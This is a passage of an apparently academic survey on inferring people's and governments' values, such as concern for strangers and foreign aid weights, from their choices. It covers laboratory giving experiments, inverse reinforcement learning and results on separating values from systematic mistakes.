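No purely selfish type appeared, although nearly a quarter of Andreoni and Miller's students had been perfectly selfish. The price of giving may explain the difference. Giving the other student a dollar cost at least 33 cents in most of Andreoni and Miller's sessions, and at least 25 cents in the remaining one. A moderate altruist who would pay only 15 cents would have kept everything. Similarly, an official who has only ever turned down expensive ways to help foreigners may still care about them a little.

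The method did not work for everyone. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 of their 174 students. These 14 switched back and forth as the cost of giving rose, and their estimated β was close to zero, so their choices carried almost no information about their values.

An estimate of w can also combine several motives. When two people divide a fixed sum, every dollar given helps the recipient and narrows the gap between them, so the gift could come from altruism or from a dislike of inequality. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, separated the two motives by drawing all the payoffs at random. They fitted 526 possible utility functions to the choices of 73 people, again assuming noisy choice. The best one had separate weights for a person's own payoff (0.68 on average), a stranger's payoff (0.05) and the discomfort of being ahead (0.26). A third of the people had a negative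 weight on the stranger's payoff. After the researchers excluded those with negative weights, the remaining 30 people weighted their own payoff, on average, about nine times as heavily as the stranger's.

This figure measures something different from the w of 0.33 in Zurich, which may be partly why it seems much less generous. Bruhin and colleagues' model counts a dislike of having more than the other person as concern for them, while Stanley and colleagues count it separately. Someone who shares because of that dislike can therefore get a low weight for altruism in Stanley and colleagues' model.

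Stanley and colleagues also tested their method on simulated people whose true weights they knew. The correlation between true and estimated weights was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for the discomfort of being ahead. But the simulated people followed the same utility function that the researchers used to analyse them, whereas a different function better fitted 37 of the 73 real people. The simulation therefore shows that the method can recover altruism when people follow the assumed function, but it did not test how well the method works when they follow another.

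### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Generosity outside the laboratory is usually part of a longer activity. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer generosity from how people played a video game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. A second cook worked in the kitchen next door, where the onions were further from the stove, and called for help when passing by empty-handed. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups. Players did not know that the second cook was a computer program.

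The researchers expected Latino players to share more than White players because earlier work had described Latino culture as more collectivist. In the first round, Latino players shared on average 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in this round.

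In the second round the players swapped kitchens, and a randomly chosen half of them worked beside a program that gave them onions. These players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. So a minute of help was enough to change the behaviour an observer would use to infer their values.

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the player passed the onion to the other cook. The researchers then trained a separate agent on each group's sequences, using a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers.

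Both agents learned to value onions in their own pot, but the reward they attached to the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players. On this scale, an agent trained only on sharing would score 1 and one trained only on keeping would score 0. The learned rewards differ by a factor of more than three, while the players' sharing differed by a factor of less than two, so we can't use the rewards to work out how many times more generous one group was.

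The difference carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers also tried a new task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents have unpredictable expenses, and the donor is penalised for running out. The agent trained on Latino players donated more. However, the researchers had decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money", and had copied the rewards across. An agent that gets more reward when the other has money will tend to donate more. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would differ in it.

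The design also can't show that culture caused the difference in sharing. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The difference between the groups remained after controlling for gender, age and political orientation, but other factors might explain it, such as practice with video games, since a skilled player loses less time by helping. The measure also divides onions shared by soups delivered, so if two players each share one onion, the slower player scores higher.

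Drawing conclusions about values is even harder. Players received a flat $2, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask players what they believed about the other cook or what they meant to do. A player who kept every onion may not have cared, or may not have noticed the call for help, and the agent would have learned the same low reward either way.

### When a larger gift looks less generous

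The players in these games had known resources, but an observer often can't tell how much a giver could afford. Horner, Btesh and colleagues studied how people judge generosity in that situation in *When giving more makes you look worse*. They asked 129 people in Britain and the United States to imagine receiving money from a series of fictional givers, each of whom had won either $20 or $100 in a raffle. Participants saw the size of each gift and, in half the cases, how much the giver had won. They then rated how much the giver cared about them from 1 to 7.

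Participants rated larger gifts as more caring when they knew how much the giver had, but when they didn't know, they rated a $25 gift as less caring than a $20 gift. Someone who gives $25 must have had $100 and kept three quarters of it, whereas someone who gives $20 might have given everything they had.

Horner and colleagues modelled the participants as observers who use Bayes' rule to infer both the giver's wealth and the giver's w, assuming that givers are noisily rational. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average ratings. Participants departed from the model in one way, by paying too little attention to the raffle's odds. They treated a 20% chance of a rich giver as if it were about 41%, and an 80% chance as if it were about 61%.

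The model also helps to explain why a gift's share of the giver's wealth matters. Leaving out a term that deals with gifts of zero, a giver with E dollars who gives away a gets a value of

ln(E − a) + w ln(a)

Because of the logarithms, an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more. Someone with E dollars does best to give the amount a for which a / (E − a) = w. If w is 1/3, someone with $100 gives $25 and someone with $20 gives $5. They care equally and give the same share, but comparing totals would make the richer one look five times as generous. This is a reason to compare governments' aid as a share of national income.

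Shares can mislead too, because the formula assumes that the recipient has nothing except the gift. Suppose the recipient already has $10 and both givers have a w of 0.5. The giver with $20 would give nothing, while the giver with $100 would give about $27. If both gave the same share, the richer one would have the lower w.

Horner and colleagues point out that a larger gift won't always look worse. It did here because givers had one of only two amounts, so giving $25 instead of $20 revealed which amount they had. The money was also hypothetical, and because the givers were fictional, there was no real concern to compare the ratings with. The experiment therefore measured how people infer generosity, but not how accurately they do so.

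### Do the estimates hold in other settings?

An estimate of someone's concern for others is more useful if it predicts choices that the researcher did not use to make it. Andreoni and Miller's estimates predicted average giving in other dictator games well. They were less accurate for games in which people contribute to a shared pot, where people contributed less in the final round than predicted. Bruhin and colleagues predicted the same students' behaviour in other games almost as well from their three types as from a separate estimate for each student. But students who were averse to being behind sometimes repaid a person who had trusted them, even at moderate cost, although their weights implied they never would.

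People's apparent concern also depends on circumstances that don't change the payoffs. In Zurich, the typical student who was ahead would pay 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, but up to 50 cents if that person had just treated them kindly. *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) notes that dictator-game results often change with the details of the experiment. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% of the money when giving a dollar cost a dollar. In two double-blind studies that Andreoni and Miller cite, where even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, people gave only 9% and 15%.

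When researchers control the stakes, the options and what people believe about them, the method can recover a fairly stable rate at which people give up their own money so that a stranger gets more. But that rate may partly reflect a wish to look generous. Governments announce their aid publicly, so their spending could overstate their concern for the same reason.

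## Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

The laboratory estimates of generosity depended on a model of how people choose, usually the noisily rational one. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person turns values into actions can't infer those values from behaviour, however long they watch and in however many situations. Every possible set of values fits the behaviour equally well.

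### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns values into actions, and includes all of the agent's skills, biases and bad habits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's policy π, which is what it would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

For example, a chess player may want to win, while her planner looks three moves ahead and tends to overlook knights. The observer sees only the moves. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching can't help. Any planner and reward function that together produce that policy form a compatible pair, and the observer has to choose among these pairs.

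Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as their arbitrary unit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious harmless ambiguity, which remains even when the noisily rational model is correct. An observer can't rule out that a traveller gets a bonus on reaching each city and an equivalent penalty on leaving it, because the two cancel out and affect no decision. The ambiguity in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is more serious, because the competing reward functions differ on what would be good for the agent.

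### Rival explanations of one budget

Suppose a government keeps its aid budget steady in ordinary years, raises it when a famine abroad is in the news, and cuts it in a recession. A sensible explanation is that ministers care somewhat about hungry people abroad but tend to forget them when news coverage stops. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate, that would fit any behaviour.

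| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for what the government did | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |

All three predict every budget exactly. With the perfect planner, the government wants exactly the budgets it passes and never makes a mistake. With the perverse planner, it fails at everything it wants. The indifferent planner would do the same whatever the government valued, so we could replace its zero rewards with any others, including ones that count foreigners and citizens equally. This proves the theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

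If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation, the ministers want foreigners to go hungry but are bad at bringing it about. The two reversals cancel out, so the predictions stay the same. An AI system that tried to help these ministers would do opposite things under the two explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a system does, its result falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that the ministers' behaviour can't rule out.

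### Why not take the simplest explanation?

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists often reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost certainly takes a long one.

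Preferring shorter descriptions doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits to write down. A program can contain that pair, run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, and then add either "do this regardless" or "reward 1 for doing this". If the extra steps take 10 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,010 bits. Each puts nearly all the complexity into either the planner or the reward function, but the total hardly changes.

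A sensible pair may well be longer, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If it is 1,030 bits long, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the degenerate pairs start out at least a million times as probable as the sensible one. Both kinds fit the behaviour perfectly, so further observation can't change those odds.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is not. They argue that a sensible pair has to include the details of human biases, which are very intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong add that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even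 within one person, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. If the budgets really do result from concern and forgetfulness, describing both may be the shortest way to generate the budgets. Similarly, the laws of motion and the planets' starting positions are much shorter than a record of the planets' movements, even though we can also use them to work out what would have happened if a planet had started elsewhere. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But the mirror image would be longer only by two minus signs, whose length depends on the programming language, so its extra length is a weak reason to conclude that a government that feeds people wants them to be fed.

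### Three buttons

Armstrong gives a much smaller example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H can press button 0 or button 1 each turn. It starts with button 0 and switches buttons whenever someone else presses a third button, X. After many turns H shuts down. This describes H completely, but at least three reward functions fit the description.

If H values pressing button 0, X overrides its wishes, like forced brain surgery. If H values pressing button 1, X frees it to do what it already wanted, like a release from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which button H enjoys, so that H is perfectly rational throughout. Similarly, a ministry might fund clinics abroad until a new party joins the coalition, then switch to promoting exports. The new party may have overruled the ministry, freed it to do what it already wanted, or changed what it values.

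Readers of Armstrong's post objected that H is too simple to have values, just as a retractable pen has none even though it behaves differently after someone presses its button. Armstrong replied that H is an illustration, not a proof, and that many unexamined human values are swayed by similarly arbitrary things. Another reader suggested watching how behaviour changes with experience. If a small child choosing between a cricket and a cupcake first tries the cricket and cries, but reliably picks the cupcake by the fiftieth time, the child probably prefers cupcakes.

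*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formally develops a related idea, in which an observer watches someone learn to act well. The observer has to assume only that the person's choices improve, not that they are nearly perfect from the start. But this is still an assumption about the planner, since a perverse learner would instead get steadily better at avoiding what it valued.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

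Such a premise is a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to value or how rational their behaviour is that can't be derived from observations alone. The noisily rational model includes the assumption that errors are random, which implies that whatever people do regularly must reflect their values.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If this keeps happening, an observer who assumes the student's errors are random will conclude that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines, while one who assumes that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time.

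The ministry with two programmes has the same problem. Varying the stakes separated its concern for foreigners from the noise in its choices and gave a welfare weight of 1/6. But suppose the ministry counts foreigners and citizens equally, while its officials consistently notice only a sixth of the benefits abroad. A foreign programme that produces 60 units looks to them like one that produces 10. Both explanations predict the same percentages for every pair of programmes, so varying the stakes can't separate low concern from a consistent mistake. Waste in aid creates a similar ambiguity.

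The theorem shows that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner cannot, in principle, infer its values, but inference may still work under the assumptions people ordinarily make about each other. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong imagines Alice playing poker against Bob. If she calls his bet, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Most people could tell which by watching how she responds to his flirting or hearing what she confesses to her friends, but only because they share assumptions about how people in love behave. Alice could logically love Bob and still act in every situation exactly as someone who only wanted his money would.

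Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People often agree about who is angry or too drunk to think clearly, so they must share many normative assumptions, and Armstrong hopes that machines can learn these. One reader objected that behaviour doesn't identify those assumptions any better than it identifies values. Armstrong replies that we can look inside the agent, since two programs can give the same outputs while computing different things. For a government, the nearest equivalent might be the minutes of cabinet meetings, but relying on them means assuming that the ministers meant what they said.

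### Asking people what they count as a mistake

Researchers can find out more directly which choices are mistakes by asking the people who made them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, explained six principles of consistent choice to people and asked whether they wanted their choices made for them according to each one. One principle was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. About 85% wanted the principles used, while only about 10% wanted deliberately absurd versions with the opposite recommendations.

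People then chose between lotteries and often broke the principles they had endorsed. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, gave up the principle in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. So people judged about half of their violations to be mistakes.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, got a very different result with a modified experiment. They dropped the absurd principles, whose presence may have made the real ones look better by comparison. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the principles, and let everyone revise their choices whether or not there was a conflict. Nearly 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional.

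One of their lottery comparisons shows why someone might break a principle on purpose. Lottery A pays €30 with a probability of 20%, €9 with 42% and nothing with 38%. Lottery B is the same except that it pays €9 with 38% and nothing with 42%, so A seems plainly better. But a single random number decides both lotteries, and for a fifth of the possible numbers A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 might choose B deliberately, and an observer who looked only at the odds would call the choice an error.

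People's judgments are therefore useful evidence, but their answers depend on how researchers ask. Saying "that was a mistake" is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. Treating the statement as sincere is a normative assumption, though one that most people would accept in an anonymous experiment. The assumption is less safe for governments, which have a reason to describe low spending as an oversight.

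### Starting from cases we understand

An observer could also learn about the planner from cases where a person's goal is already known, or where the person is known to choose well. Shah and colleagues tested both ideas. They first point out that it isn't enough to assume that someone plans in the same way across similar tasks, because a perfect planner and a perverse planner with the opposite goals would both do this.

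They then simulated agents moving around small mazes in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to a smaller reward nearby, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, and scored it by the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

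The network's average score was 86% when it started out imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted to the demonstrations, and about 3% without that starting point. A version that knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes scored about 90%. So a fairly mild assumption produced most of the gain, at least for simulated agents that were mostly close to perfect. No observer knows a real person's goals in seven tasks out of eight, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

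That warning matters for governments. Suppose a government funds a rural clinic only when its benefits are at least twice those of an urban one. If we assume the government values rural and urban citizens equally, we might conclude that it notices only half the benefits of distant projects. Suppose it also requires six times the benefits before funding a clinic abroad. If it notices half the benefits there too, its welfare weight for foreigners is 1/3, not the 1/6 we would infer if we assumed it noticed all of them. If it notices an even smaller share abroad, the weight is higher still.

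### Learning from uncertain decisions

Decisions can reveal more about values when they are made under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If tests were always conclusive, every competent doctor would make the same decisions, so we couldn't tell from those decisions how each doctor weighed unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack.

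Let c be the harm of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c the harm of missing a heart attack. If a patient's chance of having a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected harm of (1 − q)c, and sending the patient home has an expected harm of q(1 − c). Treatment is therefore better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats everyone above 10% and nobody below it has a c of 0.1, and so considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

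To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (ρε)

decisions, where ρ measures how densely cases fall around the threshold. If patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then ρ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

This result holds when there are only two options and the chooser always prefers getting the decision right to getting it wrong. The observer must also know how likely each option was to be right, given what the chooser saw, and enough cases must fall just above and just below the threshold. Finally, the chooser must minimise expected loss, either perfectly or as well as a limited set of rules allows.

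The limited set allows for some systematic mistakes. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but use them as well as possible. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows which information the doctor uses can still identify c, provided that a higher c never makes the doctor treat someone they would otherwise have sent home. If the observer knows only a range of possibilities for that information, the observer needs to see more decisions, and the gap between the doctor's rule and the best rules based on other information must not grow too quickly as c changes. But if the observer knows only that the doctor's average cost is close to the lowest possible, the observer can't identify c even with unlimited data.

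None of this contradicts Mindermann and Armstrong, because these conditions exclude indifferent and perverse planners from the start. But the conditions may not hold for a government. Suppose a government sends food abroad if forecasters put the chance of famine at 60% or more, and not otherwise. If ministers trust the forecasts, this implies that they consider a needless shipment one and a half times as bad as a missed famine. But if they think forecasters exaggerate, and treat a forecast of 60% as a chance of 30%, the same decisions imply that they consider a missed famine more than twice as bad as a needless shipment.

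### When the right model is not enough

Sometimes the observer knows exactly how someone goes wrong and still can't infer what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this for people who don't discount the future at a constant rate. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, which seems to describe people better, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, so the first steps of delay reduce it most.

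Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the resulting fitness 30, while going home is worth 0. If k is 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she joins, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. A naive person joins but never exercises, because she doesn't foresee this change. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins, and a resolute person joins and exercises as planned.

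Even if an observer knows that she is naive and knows her exact discount rate, her behaviour also fits a second reward function, in which she enjoys joining and doesn't care about fitness.

| What she values | Joining | Exercising | Fitness | Best plan if delay didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | −1 | −16 | 30 | Join and exercise |
| Membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | Join and go home |

In both cases, joining looks 1 unit better than going home at first, and exercising looks 1 unit worse afterwards. The noisily rational formula depends only on these differences, so the two reward functions predict the same behaviour for any β. But a friend who wants to help her should push her to exercise in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

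Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where every sequence of choices ends after a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person's discounting and exponential discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people whose choices are noisy, however much data the observer has.

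This failure arises under quite plausible assumptions, but it is easier to overcome than the one Mindermann and Armstrong describe. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern one environment at a time, and observing a different choice can sometimes settle the question. Offered instant fitness for a small fee, the woman would probably accept if she valued fitness and refuse if she only liked being a member.

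A government that sets a distant target for aid and never raises its budget is like the woman who joins the gym. It may want the result but keep putting off the spending, or it may mainly value making the announcement. We would learn more about which is true from how it responds to a chance to help immediately and without publicity than from another missed target.

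## How wrong do the inferred values become when errors are systematic?

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long record, but many real mistakes err in the same direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who assumes random errors will conclude that this person prefers smoking to quitting, and each new cigarette will make the observer more confident. The observer may also predict the person's behaviour very well, since someone who smoked today will probably smoke tomorrow.

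Observers have to make some assumption about errors, because they can't separate values from mistakes using behaviour alone. But some wrong assumptions distort the inferred values much more than others.

### Donuts, noodles and a longer walk

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares several explanations of a poor choice at once. They assumed that people are noisily rational but may also have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically, like the woman who joins a gym and never exercises. The program calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate and noise, and then applies Bayes' rule.

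They tested it on simple maps of a neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Her route makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started. An observer who assumes random errors must conclude that she is very erratic. But she may have failed to foresee temptation, preferring the cafe from a distance and the donut once it was right in front of her. In that case she values the cafe more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donut as she passes.

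Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, perhaps because she knows she would have given in to temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there, found it shut and settled for the cafe. Her walk would then be evidence that she likes noodles best, although she never ate any. Similarly, a government that ships grain to a region with a good harvest may care about hunger but have old information.

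In the last example, someone eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once. An observer who counted only the meals, with β = 1, would infer that donuts are worth ln 2 (about 0.69) units more than the cafe, but the program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. On the one visit to the cafe, the person had taken Beth's detour, which is hard to explain unless they were avoiding temptation. The probability rose further when the researchers set the program to assume less noise.

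These diners were invented and had no true preferences to check the program against, so Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. This is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split.

People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. After seeing the diner choose the cafe twice, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people, who had not seen those earlier choices, more often wrote that the diner had not known which shops were open or simply liked one shop better.

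### When a bias reveals more than good judgment

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much a wrong model of behaviour distorts inferred values, using simulated people whose true rewards were known. A perfect planner adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever it may lead to, then takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues created biases by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

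| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy rationality |
| Chances of each outcome | Good outcomes seem likelier, or luck seems easier to control | Optimism, illusion of control |
| Size of each reward | Losses count for more than equal gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | Only the best moment counts | Neglect of duration |
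| Discounting | Later rewards count for too little, or not at all | Short-sightedness |

They put these simulated people in 20 small random environments and let an observer watch up to 30 steps of behaviour. The observer knew the person's exact bias and had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions the person had. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfect planner.

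Perfect planners with different values often do the same thing, like the doctors whose tests are always conclusive. A perfect official helps Amina every time, whether w is 0.5 or 1. A noisily rational official helps her more often when w is 1, so a long record of the official's choices shows which weight is right.

Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. One of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds has a small reward nearby and a large one beyond a dangerous hole. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth anything, so we can tell from the planner's choice whether the small reward has value.

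Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged normally. This difference gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

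Inferring values from biased behaviour depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the estimates could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

Suppose a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby shop worth 2 because they never think about a distant one. An observer considers it equally likely that the distant shop is worth 1 or 10 to the walker, and wrongly assumes that the walker is noisily rational with β = 1. A noisily rational person would choose the nearby shop 73% of the time if the distant shop was worth 1, but only 0.03% of the time if it was worth 10. After a single trip, the observer therefore lowers the probability of 10 from 50% to about 0.05%. If the true value is 10, the observer's beliefs were more accurate before the trip. An observer who knew how far ahead the walker looks would have stayed at 50%.

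The model of the bias does not have to be exact to help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still inferred values much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed limit on how far ahead someone looks, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. So an observer who suspects that a government looks no further than the next election might do better with a rough model of that than with none. But Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, and a real person or government may have several biases at once.

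### How accurate does the model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how people's values lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions in psychology. No observer is likely to have such an account, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values.

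Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of how a person chooses can cause a huge error in the inferred values. In a version of their example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. Their taste is described by a number θ, with a higher θ meaning they prefer higher settings. They choose 0.9, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers a high θ.

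But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 have a fixation that makes them a billion times likelier to choose settings in a band around 0.9. The band can be so narrow that they still hardly ever choose a setting inside it, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the observer's model predicts. Yet choosing a setting inside the band is overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0.

Hong and colleagues show that someone could construct such a case for any record of behaviour, as long as the actions vary continuously. But they consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the fixation has to fall on exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

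They also proved a more reassuring result, which holds when choices respond to values in a regular way. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. This condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding still can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition,

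average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. D is zero when the two match exactly. The limit is linear, so a model with half the D has half the maximum error.

A linear limit can still be too high to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

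2nR|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where n is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward, γ* the person's real discount factor and γ̃ the one the observer assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a real factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, this limit is 40. But D would be only about 14 if the model gave a one-in-a-million chance to something the person always did, so the limit rules out very little.

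The errors in their experiments followed a much more regular pattern. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the observer's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did. But every change in this test moved the model straight towards the players' real behaviour, and a researcher who has to guess people's biases may not improve a model so steadily.

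### Which mistakes are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what an observer can still infer correctly with a wrong model. They assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy and models the person as noisily rational.

If the observer wants to rank all possible policies as the person would, a wrong β does no harm, because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred values. Any other error in the behavioural model can make the ranking wrong.

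This guarantee doesn't help much with welfare weights. In the first choice made by the ministry with two programmes, every positive β correctly ranks the home programme higher, but w could still be anything below 0.25.

If the observer only wants to know which policies are best for the person, many more errors are harmless. It is enough that the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, even if their choices don't follow the exponential formula. An official who picks the best project 60% of the time and otherwise draws lots would meet this condition. Someone who prefers the cafe but gives in to donuts two times out of three would not, because they choose the worse option most often.

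A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to can spoil both kinds of inference. An example is the traveller who may get a bonus on reaching each city and a penalty on leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 90 now exactly cancels a penalty of 100 one step later, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't rule out that the traveller gets both. If the traveller's real discount factor is 0.95, the penalty is equivalent to 95 now, and visiting any city brings a net loss of 5. With a bonus of 90,000 and a penalty of 100,000, the net loss would be 5,000. The inferred values can therefore be wrong by any amount, even though the discount factor is wrong by only 0.05.

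Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended this analysis with a measure of the distance between two reward functions, which runs from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing reward values directly. For example, a value of 0.001 for saving a life is very close to −0.001, but the two lead to opposite actions. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true.

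On Skalse and Abate's measure, even the smallest error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function at least halfway from the true one to its opposite. A tiny change in the observed behaviour can cause an even larger error. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time is almost impossible to distinguish from someone who does so 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences.

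These are worst cases, and they partly reflect the measure, which ignores how strong a preference is. Serving coffee to someone who slightly prefers tea is a small mistake. But an observer who doesn't know β can't tell someone who barely cares from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Skalse and Abate add that the results may be less severe if the observer can rule out some reward functions in advance. In the traveller's case, it would help to rule out a bonus of 90,000 for passing through a city.

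### Options that people never considered

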